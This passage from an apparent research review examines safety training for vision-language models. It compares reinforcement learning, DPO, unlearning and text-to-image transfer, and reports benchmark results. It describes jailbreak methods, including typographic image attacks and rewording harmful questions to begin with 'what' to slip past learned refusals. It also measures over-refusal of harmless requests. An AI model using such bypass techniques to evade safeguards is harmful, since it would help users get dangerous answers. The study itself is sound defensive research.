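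When the team trained on the blind answers without the human-ranked rejected ones, the share of safe answers was 61.1%, no better than the original model's. The blind answers helped only when combined with the ordinary pairs. Because these tests count unsafe answers, they cannot show whether BPO fixed the false refusals that motivated it. Asking the trained model about the suitcase again would test this more directly.

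### Reinforcement learning with rules and rubrics

In math, a program can check whether a model's answer is correct and reward it accordingly. Safety has no such check, so researchers have tried to build rewards from fixed rules or from rubrics that a judging model applies. Two recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest:

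A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. No one has to prepare a preferred answer in advance.

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Qwen3-VL-Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The model must label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, then refuse or help accordingly. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for about 3,000 examples drawn mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and the team discarded uncertain cases.

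Half the reward is for the labels and half for the behavior. If the format or the label for the combination is wrong, the reward is zero. If the model labels the combination and the text of an unsafe request correctly but mislabels the image, it earns 0.875 for refusing and 0.375 for complying. The scheme directly rewards judging the combination correctly, which models fail to do when they engage in modality cheating, because the same text can need a different response with a different image.

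The program checks only for agreement with GPT-5's labels, although the team calls the reward verifiable. The program detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a model could in principle earn the reward by apologizing and then giving harmful instructions.

The table gives results for the 4B model. Higher safety scores are better, and MOSSBench contains only harmless requests.

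| Training | FigStep safety score | SIUO safety score | MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 27.0% |
| VLGuard | 96.3 | 90.4 | 98.3% |
| TiS | 98.4 | 91.3 | 68.7% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 93.9 | 24.3% |

SafeGRPO was the only one of these training methods that improved safety without making the model refuse more harmless requests, and the difference on MOSSBench is very large. However, each method used different data, so the table cannot show how much of this was due to reinforcement learning.

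Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, instead train a model to describe the image before it answers. A judging model, gpt-oss-20b, scores the answer's usefulness u and its risk h from 0 to 5, and the answer earns

reward = u · 0.35^h

A fully useful, harmless answer earns 5, while an equally useful answer with a risk of 3 earns only 0.21. A separate reward covers the description. A text-only model answers the question from the description alone, and the VLM earns this reward only if both answers treat the request as equally safe or unsafe. Average safety fell by 6.5 points when the team removed the answer reward and by 2.5 points when it removed the description reward.

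The formula can reward a fully harmful answer more than a refusal. Under the rubric, a refusal that does not engage with the request has a usefulness of 0 and gets no reward, while a fully harmful answer with a usefulness of 5 and a risk of 5 gets 0.03. The difference is tiny, but GRPO divides by the spread within the group. If seven of eight answers were flat refusals and the eighth was fully harmful, the harmful one would get a strongly positive A_i from this reward. Such groups may be rare, and the trained models did become safer on average, but never rewarding a harmful answer more than a refusal would remove the risk. The team acknowledges that its reward is not fully verifiable.

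### Comparisons with supervised training

Few of these trials can show whether training on ranked pairs works better than imitating safe answers. Lee and colleagues used supervised training on VLGuard with one base model and DPO on SPA-VL with another. Ji and colleagues compared several preference methods, and Li and colleagues compared BPO with DPO, but neither comparison includes supervised training on the same pairs. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) reports that a form of PPO beat supervised training on LLaVA-1.5, but in an unusual setting where the language model receives features from an intermediate layer of the image encoder. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* reports that PPO beat both supervised training and DPO, but at recognizing unsafe images rather than refusing requests.

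Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on SPA-VL with each method for the same number of steps. The scores below are averages over five safety tests and six tests of visual ability, and higher is better.

| Training | Safety, direct answer | Safety, description first | Ability, direct answer | Ability, description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 40.4 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Supervised | 42.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 | 46.9 |
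| DPO | 39.5 | 41.4 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
| SafeCap | 50.8 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 53.1 |

Supervised training improved safety slightly more than DPO did but reduced ability more. SafeCap did far better than both, even without the description it was trained to write. With the description, its safety score on FigStep rose from 35.8 to 84.0, compared with 37.2 for DPO. Three repeat runs, stopped halfway, gave results similar to one another, so the results are unlikely to be due to luck.

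Although both methods trained for the same number of steps, SafeCap used more resources. Its model wrote eight new answers for every prompt and got feedback on each from a judging model, while DPO had only the fixed pairs. DPO's small gain may also mean that 200 steps were too few for it.

The advantage also depends on the starting model. Qwen3.5-4B-Base had not been through the usual instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned version already scored 57.0 on safety when it answered directly. Asking it to describe the image first lowered the score to 50.4, and SafeCap training raised it back to 57.1. After training, the smaller 2B version scored 46.0 with the description, below the 51.2 it scored before training without one.

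None of the three methods made the base model better at judging situations. On MSSBench, where always helping or always refusing scores 50%, the model scored 52.9% before training when it described the image first. It scored 49.5% after supervised training, 52.9% after DPO and 49.3% after SafeCap.

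## Transfer experiments: training on text, testing on images

Text refusals are easier to collect than refusals with images, so developers would save a lot of work if safety training on text alone also protected a VLM against harmful requests with images. It might, because the same language backbone processes image tokens and text, and the answer is always text. But experiments on the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, have given opposite results.

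The best-known negative result comes from Zong and colleagues, who trained the model on a text-only refusal dataset, Safety LLaMA, plus the 5,000 helpful examples they had used with VLGuard. ASR on AdvBench fell from 6.5% to zero, and from 78.3% to 8.9% when the request also told the model to begin its reply agreeably. On FigStep, which puts the request inside the image, ASR fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. The request's placement might explain that failure, but ASR also barely moved, from 87.5% to 85.1%, on VLGuard's unsafe questions about safe images, where the harm is in the typed words.

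The training mix may explain this. All the refusals were text-only, while the helpful examples came from LLaVA's own training data, most of which includes images. The model could have learned to refuse harmful text when it came alone and to help whenever the input included an image. Training on the same refusals with text-only helpful examples would test this. Zong and colleagues tried text-only helpful examples with VLGuard, but not with the text-only refusals.

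### Unlearning objectives

The main positive result comes from unlearning, which differs from teaching a refusal. In refusal training, the developer pairs a harmful request x with a refusal y_r and minimizes

L_refuse = −log p_θ(y_r | x)

The harmful answer y_h does not appear in this loss. Training makes it less likely mainly by making a refusal more likely at the start of the answer. The model has had little training in how to stop once an attack gets it to begin a harmful answer.

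Unlearning trains on the harmful answer itself. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, minimizes

L_GA = log p_θ(y_h | x)

This probability is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the harmful words before it, so the model also becomes less likely to continue a harmful answer it has already begun. But the loss has no lower limit, and training keeps pushing the probability down at full strength after the harmful answer has become practically impossible. This can damage the model's ordinary language.

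Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. It is essentially the DPO loss without the preferred answer:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π_θ(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x)))

At the start of training, its gradient is the same as that of gradient ascent. The gradient is multiplied by 2σ(β · log-ratio), which shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, this factor is 0.24 at a log-ratio of −20 and about 0.01 at −50. For a 100-token answer, a log-ratio of −50 corresponds to each token being about 40% less likely on average.

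Representation misdirection works on activations instead of answers:

L_RM = mean over harmful text of ‖h_θ(t) − c · u‖² + α · mean over ordinary text of ‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h_θ(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activation, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. The first term replaces the activations for harmful text with a meaningless vector, and the second keeps those for ordinary text unchanged. The model is then more likely to write nonsense about a harmful topic than to refuse. Whether a harmful image has the same effect depends on how closely its activations resemble those of harmful text, so the modality gap could limit transfer.

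None of these three losses specifies what the model should output instead of the harmful answer, so developers who want a clear refusal have to add a loss term that trains for one.

### Textual unlearning on LLaVA

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used gradient ascent with such a term. Their loss was

L = 0.5 · L_GA + L_refuse + KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

L_refuse trains the model to give a short stock refusal, and the KL term keeps its output on ordinary questions close to that of the original model. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text dataset, and the ordinary ones from TruthfulQA. The team trained only LoRA adapters in the language backbone. For comparison, they also trained with images, using either FigStep or a larger attack collection called JailBreakV. The table gives ASRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured with Llama Guard.

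| Training | Harmful data | ASR, Jailbreak in Pieces | ASR, miniJailBreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.7% | 37.5% | None |
| Textual unlearning | PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning with images | FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusals with images | FigStep | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusals with images | JailBreakV | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

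Textual unlearning worked best and took less than a sixth of the time. It did equally well on LLaVA-1.6-7B, where ASR fell from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.7% to 1.6% on miniJailBreakV.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit. Their comparison is too uneven to support this, because FigStep is a small set in a single format, while PKU-SafeRLHF covers far more kinds of harm. Refusal training on the more varied JailBreakV did nearly as well as textual unlearning. Unlearning clearly did better than refusal training in the two FigStep rows, which are a fairer test of the two methods because the harmful requests are the same.

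The result on Jailbreak in Pieces is the strongest evidence for transfer. These attacks show the dangerous object only in the image and use a generic prompt, such as one asking how to make the things shown. In one of the paper's examples, the unlearned model named the drug equipment in the picture and then declined to help. Transfer may work because putting the harmful content into words triggers behavior the model learned from text, although a few examples can't establish this.

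Studies disagree about how much textual unlearning harms a model's general abilities. Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy on VQA-v2, a test of short questions about images, stayed at about 68%, while a reward model's average score for the answers to TruthfulQA test questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and got a model that scored zero on both MME and MM-Vet because it kept repeating itself. Its score on MMStar fell from 33.7 to 17.8. Its near-perfect safety scores mean little, since a model that only repeats itself gives no usable harmful answers. An unlimited loss can cause this kind of damage, but in the original experiment the share of distinct tokens in the model's answers went up, so the outcome may depend on the training settings.

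### Harm stated in the text

Hu and colleagues propose that text-only training looks good because many image tests state the harm in the typed request as well. A model can then refuse without using the image. They call this "visual safety information leakage" and define it with a safety judge J. A harmful pair leaks if

J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

They used a vision version of Llama Guard 3 to judge four test sets. On VLSafe, it flagged 91.4% of the pairs as harmful, and 91.1% when given only the text. The difference was also below one percentage point on the other three sets.

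This measurement is weaker than it looks because the judge flagged only 54.8% of the pairs from FigStep's question set and 30.9% of those from HarmBench's image set. If it misses harm that only the image shows, those pairs drop out of the calculation and leakage looks almost universal. Still, the team's examples show that leakage occurs. In one, the typed request repeats the content of the typographic image. Transfer on such a version of FigStep's questions doesn't contradict the failure to transfer that Zong and colleagues found on the standard attack, where only the image contains the request.

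In response, the team built VLSBench, a test set of 2,241 image-text pairs without this leakage. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions until the wording was harmless, and the team then matched them with generated or existing images. In one example, the question is about getting fast results "with this equipment", and the image shows drugs and syringes. A refusal or an adequate warning counts as safe.

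The team trained models on either text-only refusals or VLGuard, an image-text dataset. The table gives the share of safe answers on VLSBench and on VLSafe, where the text queries reveal the harmful content of the images.

| Model and training | VLSafe | VLSBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 25.3% | 6.6% | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text refusals | 99.6% | 14.0% | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 96.0% | 21.3% | 25.8 |
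| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 77.5% | 13.8% | 53.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text refusals | 99.9% | 67.4% | 46.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | 99.2% | 78.4% | 30.3 |

The LLaVA results fit the leakage explanation, since training on text refusals nearly solved VLSafe but did little on VLSBench. The results also show that ordinary refusal training can transfer to images without an unlearning term.

The Qwen2-VL results are harder to fit into this pattern. Training with images still improved performance on VLSBench more, but training on text refusals produced about five-sixths of that improvement. Either this newer model applies safety training on text to images much better, or the training made it more cautious in general. VLSBench results can't show which, because the benchmark contains only unsafe image-text pairs and so doesn't test whether the model also refuses safe ones.

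A smaller experiment suggests that general caution affects safety scores. On 200 VLSBench questions, untrained Qwen2-VL answered 16.0% safely with the image and 29.5% without it. The text alone doesn't reveal the danger, so a safe answer on this test doesn't prove that a model recognized the harm.

The same experiment points to a problem that isn't specific to images. With written captions in place of the images, two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave safe answers to only 22.0% and 33.5% of the questions. The captions described the danger, but the models mostly failed to connect it with a harmless-sounding question. Safety training that doesn't cover these combinations in text is unlikely to cover them in images.

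### The same requests in different places

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate these cases better in *SEA* by testing on MM-SafetyBench, which presents the same harmful requests in four forms. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text examples, then compared this training with VLGuard and their own method, SEA. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) and MME scores.

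| Training | Text only | Related picture | Typed text in image | Picture and typed text | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 30.2% | 27.3% | 62.8% | 1486 |
| Text refusals | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 37.7% | 1157 |
| Text DPO | 6.8% | 22.6% | 17.2% | 52.8% | 1433 |
| VLGuard | 3.5% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 11.2% | 1304 |
| SEA refusals | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 1114 |
| SEA DPO | 7.3% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 23.2% | 1463 |

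Training on text refusals transferred well to related pictures and to images of text, even though MM-SafetyBench removes the harmful phrase from the text prompt. It transferred much less well to images that combined a picture with text. Text DPO matched refusal training on text-only prompts but transferred far less to images.

Part of the improvement from text refusals may come from lost ability, because the MME score fell by more than a fifth. The low starting ASR of 27.3% on typed text also calls for some caution, since Li and colleagues, who tested Blind Preference Optimization, measured 71.5% for LLaVA-1.5 on that version of the test.

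### Carrying text safety over to images

SEA turns a text safety dataset into something like an image dataset without using any images. For each harmful request, GPT-4o-mini picks out the dangerous object or activity and replaces it in the text with a phrase such as "this product". The team then starts from the encoder's output for a blank image and adjusts it, with the whole VLM frozen, until the model describes it as showing the missing item. With E as the adjusted output and P as the projector, this means finding

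E* = the E that minimizes −mean log p(y | q, P(E))

One question q asks what the image shows, and another asks about its style. For each q, y is the intended answer. Developers then train the model to refuse the reworded request when it comes with E*.

Each example takes up to 24 seconds on one consumer graphics card, or about 20 hours for 3,000 examples. When the team used new wording to ask about the content, LLaVA-1.5 named the intended item 88% of the time and Qwen2-VL 70%. Most of the synthetic inputs therefore convey the intended content to the models.

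SEA cut the attack success rate (ASR) on pictures with typed text to 2.7%, far lower than training on text refusals alone did. But SEA's reworded requests follow MM-SafetyBench's pattern, so the model may have learned to refuse that format. The version trained on refusals also lost a quarter of its MME score. Lu and colleagues recommend DPO, which preserved the model's ability but left ASR at 23.2%.

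Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to transfer refusals from text to images during visual training. They first asked VLMs to describe harmful images, then repeated the test with captions of the same images. LLaVA-1.6 avoided a toxic answer for 51.9% of the gun captions but only 2.0% of the gun images.

Their method, TGA, trains the model to process an image as it would process a description of it. For each training image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a loosely related text. If I, C and R are the average activations at a layer for the image, the caption and the retrieved text, the added loss is

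L_guide = sum over layers of −cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

The first term moves the image's activations toward the caption's. The second penalizes the model if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. The rest of the training follows LLaVA's usual procedure, with no refusals for images.

With Mistral-7B as the backbone, TGA raised the success rate on gun images to 30.8%, compared with 52.5% for the backbone on gun captions. The rate on bloody images reached 9.5%, compared with 12.3% on captions. Ordinary visual ability stayed about the same. TGA seems to transfer a good part of the backbone's safety to images, but it can't compensate for a backbone that is unsafe on text.

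Xu and colleagues also report that TGA beat textual unlearning. However, their comparison model has the same name as the one Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep images, so the comparison probably did not include the text-only version. The test also rewards models for refusing to describe pictures of alcohol or cigarettes, which many users would consider over-refusal.

### Newer models

Work on newer VLMs has mostly looked for shared safety mechanisms inside already trained models instead of training them on text and testing the result. D'Incà and colleagues, whose text-based refusal directions could detect unsafe images, also tested their steering method on video jailbreaks, where it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate by 59.4 percentage points. This suggests that newer models have text safety information that also applies to visual input. It doesn't show that more text training would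 make them use it, because the method changes activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) is less encouraging. It searched for individual units whose removal reduces refusals, and found between 48 and 130 per model for harmful text but at most nine for harmful images, with none in Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Removing the visual units reduced refusals by a median of 17 percentage points on images like those used to find them, but the units seem to respond to surface features of those images. Refusals of images may therefore depend on many units that each contribute a little, which this kind of search would miss, so the small number of visual units doesn't prove that text training can't transfer.

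### Which harmful inputs transfer covers

Transfer is most reliable when the harm is explicit in the typed request. In that case, text refusals and textual unlearning both work well, and attaching an image to the request usually makes little difference after training. Zong and colleagues' VLGuard result is the main exception, so developers who train on text refusals should avoid a mix in which images appear only with helpful answers.

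Training on text refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench's typed images but did almost nothing against FigStep, though both tests write the harmful content inside the image. To refuse, the model has to read the words and treat them as a request, and text training doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

A picture of a dangerous object paired with a generic request is an intermediate case. Text training can help if the model recognizes the object and connects it to what it learned from text, as it apparently did on Jailbreak in Pieces. Methods such as TGA and SEA are designed to make that connection more reliable.

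Text training is least reliable when a request is dangerous only in combination with the image. It barely helped LLaVA with these inputs, and Qwen2-VL's large improvement may partly come from becoming more cautious in general. Developers could first replace the image with a written description and test whether the backbone detects the same danger. If it doesn't, there is no text safety behavior to transfer.

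## Tests on wordings, tasks and jailbreak styles absent from training

After training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly every harmful question in VLGuard's own test set. To test what such a model has learned, researchers can change one thing about the requests, such as the opening word, the kind of output the user asks for, or how the image conveys the request. A model that refuses because a request is harmful should still refuse after the change.

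### The first word of the question

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, counted the opening words of questions in two safety datasets, VLGuard and SPA-VL. In VLGuard, more than 80% of the harmless questions open with "what", while "share" opens only harmful ones. Since the harmless questions are paired with answers and the harmful ones with refusals, a model could often predict whether to refuse from the first word alone. "What" is also the most common opening word in SPA-VL, but questions that open with it are paired with both refusals and ordinary answers.

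Researchers reworded VLGuard's harmful questions to begin with "what" and gave them to the mixed-training version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack success rate rose from near 0% to 29% with one rewording per question. When they tried several rewordings per question, they counted a success if any of them drew a harmful answer. The rate passed 50% with three rewordings and approached 90% with many.

Extra attempts help any attack, but rewordings that did not start with "what" remained ineffective even after repeated attempts. Masking the word "what" in a harmful question also made the model much more likely to refuse. Adding noise, blur or color changes to the images hardly affected the results, which is consistent with the cue being in the text.

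Training still reduced successful attacks by about two thirds when the question began with "what". In a separate table for this rewording, the ASR was 74.4% for the untrained model and 24.7% for the trained model, slightly below the 29% reported elsewhere in the paper.

The judge's results may also overstate the harm. It counted any relevant answer that was not a refusal, and its instructions covered detail and clarity rather than danger. For example, one reworded question is about what can be used to create a promotion, and a relevant answer to it could be harmless.

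### The same effect on harmless questions

Chen and colleagues also reworded harmless questions to begin with "share". With one rewording, the trained model's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%, while LLaVA without this training refused 0.4% in both cases. This test provides cleaner evidence than the attack because it requires no repeated attempts or judgment of harm.

Together, the two experiments give a rough idea of how much the model relied on wording. The table shows the proportion of VLGuard questions it refused, with one rewording where applicable. Not all of the original harmful questions begin with "share", and a minority of the original harmless ones do not begin with "what".

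| Question | Original or reworded opening associated with refusal | Original or reworded opening associated with answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.8% (original) | 70.1% ("what") |
| Harmless | 91.8% ("share") | 4.5% (original) |

On average, changing the opening moved the refusal rate by about 59 points, while changing whether the question was harmful moved it by about 37. The model had learned something about harm, since it refused harmful questions far more often than harmless ones when the opening favored an answer. But when the opening favored a refusal, it refused both at nearly the same rate.

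Which words affect refusals depends on the training data. A LLaVA model trained with PPO on SPA-VL refused about 39% of that dataset's harmless questions. Starting them with "what" raised this to nearly 79%, whereas the word had the opposite effect after VLGuard training. Adding "please", which is rare in SPA-VL, raised the attack success rate on harmful questions from about 12% to nearly 30% with one rewording and above 60% with many. The meanings of these words do not explain the results. But a rare word and a word associated with ordinary answers may weaken refusals for different reasons, so a word's frequency in the training data does not by itself predict every successful rewording.

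*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of text reasoning models, suggests why models learn such cues in training. It separates a prompt's surface features, such as format and sensitive keywords, from the content that makes the request harmful. Stock refusals are easy to predict from the surface features, so the training loss can fall before the model has learned much about the content.

The ordinary supervised loss shows how this happens. If the model gives the correct refusal token probability p, the loss pushes that token's score upward with strength

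1 − p

At p = 0.5 the strength is 0.5. If the word "share" is enough to raise p to 0.99, the strength falls to 0.01, and the example does little more to teach the model why the request is harmful.

### Does unlearning avoid the shortcut?

Chen and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, NPO and representation misdirection, on the same dataset. The table gives ASR after rewording with three attempts allowed, and refusal rates on harmless questions with one. All results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

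| Training | ASR, original | ASR, "what" | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, "share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Representation misdirection | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning was much more robust to the "what" rewording, but it lowered VQA-v2 accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. It was also more robust on MM-SafetyBench, where the same attack raised ASR to 48.8% after mixed training but only 17.3% after representation misdirection. The problem persisted in larger models. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, ASR on reworded VLGuard questions was 57.0% after mixed training and 9.0% after representation misdirection.

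The unlearned models often avoided harm by giving irrelevant answers. After representation misdirection, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave irrelevant answers to 94.0% of the original harmful questions and refused only 4.8%. NPO produced roughly equal shares of refusals and irrelevant answers.

The results on harmless questions are less convincing because the team counted only refusals, so an unlearned model that answered a harmless "share" question with irrelevant text would appear to have no problem. The team argues that unlearning avoids the shortcut because it does not train on refusal labels, but the model could still learn that "share" calls for an irrelevant answer. Unlearning still treats VLGuard's harmful and harmless questions differently, and their opening words are just as unbalanced. Checking whether the model's answers to harmless "share" questions are relevant would test this.

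### Asking for a location instead of an answer

Some VLMs can locate something in an image by marking a point on it or drawing a box around it, which researchers call visual grounding. A robot, or a program that clicks on a screen, may act directly on the coordinates of that point or box. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* tests whether refusals carry over to this kind of output.

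The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair have the same image and intent, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a location. In one pair, the user wants to know which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it will roll off and hit someone.

The pairs came from three datasets: VLSU for direct harm, BBQ-V for social stereotypes and Asimov-2.0 for dangerous physical situations. On every dataset, all five VLMs tested refused less often when asked for a location than when asked for words. The average gap ranged from 31 to 59 percentage points. On VLSU, the gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 93.6% of requests for words and 74.1% of requests for a location.

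These figures may even overstate how often the models declined to give a location, because the judge counted an empty output or a box around a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, and either could result from poor grounding ability. A system prompt telling the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on VLSU location requests from 9.7% to only 31.0%.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL's language backbone. The full training mix had 120 refusals, 100 of them to requests for locations, plus 1,400 harmless requests related to the safety topics and 1,548 ordinary grounding examples. Other versions of the mix left out one task form or one kind of harm. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for requests for words, followed by the rate for requests for locations.

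| Safety data in training | VLSU | BBQ-V | Asimov-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% / 9.7% | 88.8% / 15.0% | 45.7% / 4.9% |
| Full mix | 92.9% / 96.5% | 93.0% / 92.8% | 79.9% / 68.9% |
| Requests for words only | 86.5% / 1.8% | 88.3% / 0.0% | 63.4% / 3.0% |
| Requests for locations only | 95.6% / 94.2% | 96.3% / 91.7% | 84.8% / 71.3% |
| Direct harm only | 89.8% / 93.5% | 92.1% / 73.4% | 89.0% / 82.9% |
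| Social stereotypes only | 81.5% / 78.5% | 83.2% / 90.7% | 53.0% / 25.6% |

The full mix nearly closed the gap on VLSU and BBQ-V. The model refused only 3.7% of harmless requests for locations on VLSU, so it had not simply stopped grounding. But when the safety data contained only requests for words, the model refused harmful requests for locations less often than the untrained model did on all three datasets. Safety data with only requests for locations improved refusals for both kinds of request, although the model also refused many more harmless questions on MOSSBench.

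The paper concludes that refusals learned on requests for locations transfer to requests for words, but not the reverse. However, the two training mixes differed in more than the type of request refused. The mix with safety data only for words had 20 refusals, while the mix with safety data only for locations had 100. More importantly, the words-only mix still contained the 1,548 ordinary grounding examples, all of which gave the requested location, so the model may have learned to refuse some requests for words but always comply with requests for locations. The locations-only mix contained no examples of complying with a request for words.

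Transfer from text to images may have failed for a similar reason in Zong and colleagues' study. A fairer test of the grounding result would train both versions on the same number of refusals and give them the same amount of ordinary training in the form without refusals.

### Leaving out a kind of harm

None of the training mixes included Asimov-2.0, so it also tests unfamiliar kinds of harm. After training on the full mix, Qwen3-VL refused 97.2% of requests for locations when the target of the harm was a person, but only 59.0% when it was a robot and 64.0% when it was property. The model seems to have learned a concept that applies less reliably to other targets than to people.

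Adding more kinds of harm to the training data did not always help. Training on direct harm alone gave a refusal rate of 82.9% for Asimov-2.0 locations, compared with 68.9% for the full mix, a difference of about 23 of 164 requests. Training on stereotypes alone gave only 25.6%. Physical danger is closer to the direct harm in VLSU than to stereotypes, so the similarity between the harms in training and in the test may matter more than the number of kinds trained on.

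Measurements inside the model fit the idea that training connected grounding requests to an existing refusal signal. The researchers used harmful and harmless text to define a refusal direction, scaled so that harmless text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1. In Qwen3-VL, training on the full mix moved harmful grounding requests from 0.23 to 0.56 and harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25. The researchers did not test whether altering the direction changes refusals, so the evidence is only correlational.

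A model that has lost the ability to do a task can have the same refusal rate as one that has learned to refuse. One version trained without any examples of correct grounding was scored as refusing every harmful request for a location in VLSU. But the judge counted its empty outputs as refusals, and its success on ordinary pointing tasks fell from 65.5% to 6.7%.

### From one jailbreak style to another

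*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a small transfer experiment with typographic attacks. Two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were trained to refuse the same 500 harmful requests, one with the requests in FigStep's fixed layout and the other with varied fonts, spacing, colors and positions. The training data for both also included harmless VLGuard examples. The researchers then tested each copy on both layouts and on a different attack that cuts pictures into blocks and shuffles them.

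The table combines these results with other tests across styles. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B rows come from Zhou and colleagues, the LLaVA-1.5-7B row from Chakraborty and colleagues, and the others from *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. The MSSBench figures show how often the model failed to respond safely in unsafe situations.

| Model | Training style | Test style | ASR before → after |
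|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FigStep | FigStep | 48% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FigStep | Varied typography | 60% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Varied typography | Varied typography | 60% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Varied typography | FigStep | 48% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Either typography | Shuffled pictures | 30–32% after training |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | Dangerous object in the picture | 75.7% → 61.1% |
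| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Text refusals | FigStep | 50.0% → 3.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Text refusals | FigStep | 38.8% → 30.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Two related images (MIS) | FigStep | 38.8% → 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLGuard, mixed | MSSBench | 97.3% → 93.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Two related images (MIS) | MSSBench | 97.0% → 60.0% |

More than a quarter of the attacks with varied typography still succeeded against the copy of the model trained on FigStep's fixed layout. A smaller share of FigStep attacks succeeded against the copy trained on varied typography, which suggests that variety in the training images helps. The wording of the requests can't explain the difference, because both copies were trained on the same requests. But the experiment used only one model, and both copies did much worse against shuffled pictures than against the typography they had trained on.

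Training on text refusals gave less consistent results. It nearly eliminated harmful answers to FigStep in LLaVA-1.5-13B but barely helped InternVL2.5-8B. Zong and colleagues also found little improvement in the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, though they used different training data and a different judge. A model's resistance to FigStep therefore depends on more than whether its training included typed images.

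Even a near-zero ASR on FigStep is weak evidence of safety on requests that are dangerous only in combination with the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B with mixed VLGuard training refused every FigStep request but failed in 93.0% of MSSBench's unsafe situations.

### Separating the harm from the cue

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, give a useful definition of a shortcut. Let R be the response, V the image and T the text. A model relies on a shortcut when its response is close to

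P(R | T) or P(R | V), instead of P(R | V, T)

The model bases its decision on only the text or only the image, even though it should use both. A safety test can't reveal this if one of the two is enough to identify every harmful request it contains.

Their benchmark includes 1,087 safety examples in which the danger depends on combining the image and the text. For comparison, they used Gemini to rewrite each pair as a single text request. The 16 VLMs often did worse on the image-and-text version than on the text-only version, but their text-only scores were also unsatisfactory. Some of the difference may come from the rewriting, which can make the danger more obvious. The poor text-only scores suggest that the models also have trouble recognizing these dangers without an image.

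Liu and colleagues also found that models with better safety and bias scores often refused more of the harmless requests, as a model that relies on alarming cues would. A model that recognizes the harm itself should refuse harmful requests that lack such cues and answer harmless requests that contain them. Tests that use only harmful requests cannot show whether a model answers the harmless ones.

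*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) notes that safety labels can correlate with which image is used, its pixel statistics or the wording of the question. It proposes controls such as pairing the same image with both a harmful and a harmless request, so that the image alone cannot reveal which request is harmful. Researchers in visual question answering needed similarly balanced pairs after finding that models could answer questions without looking at the images.

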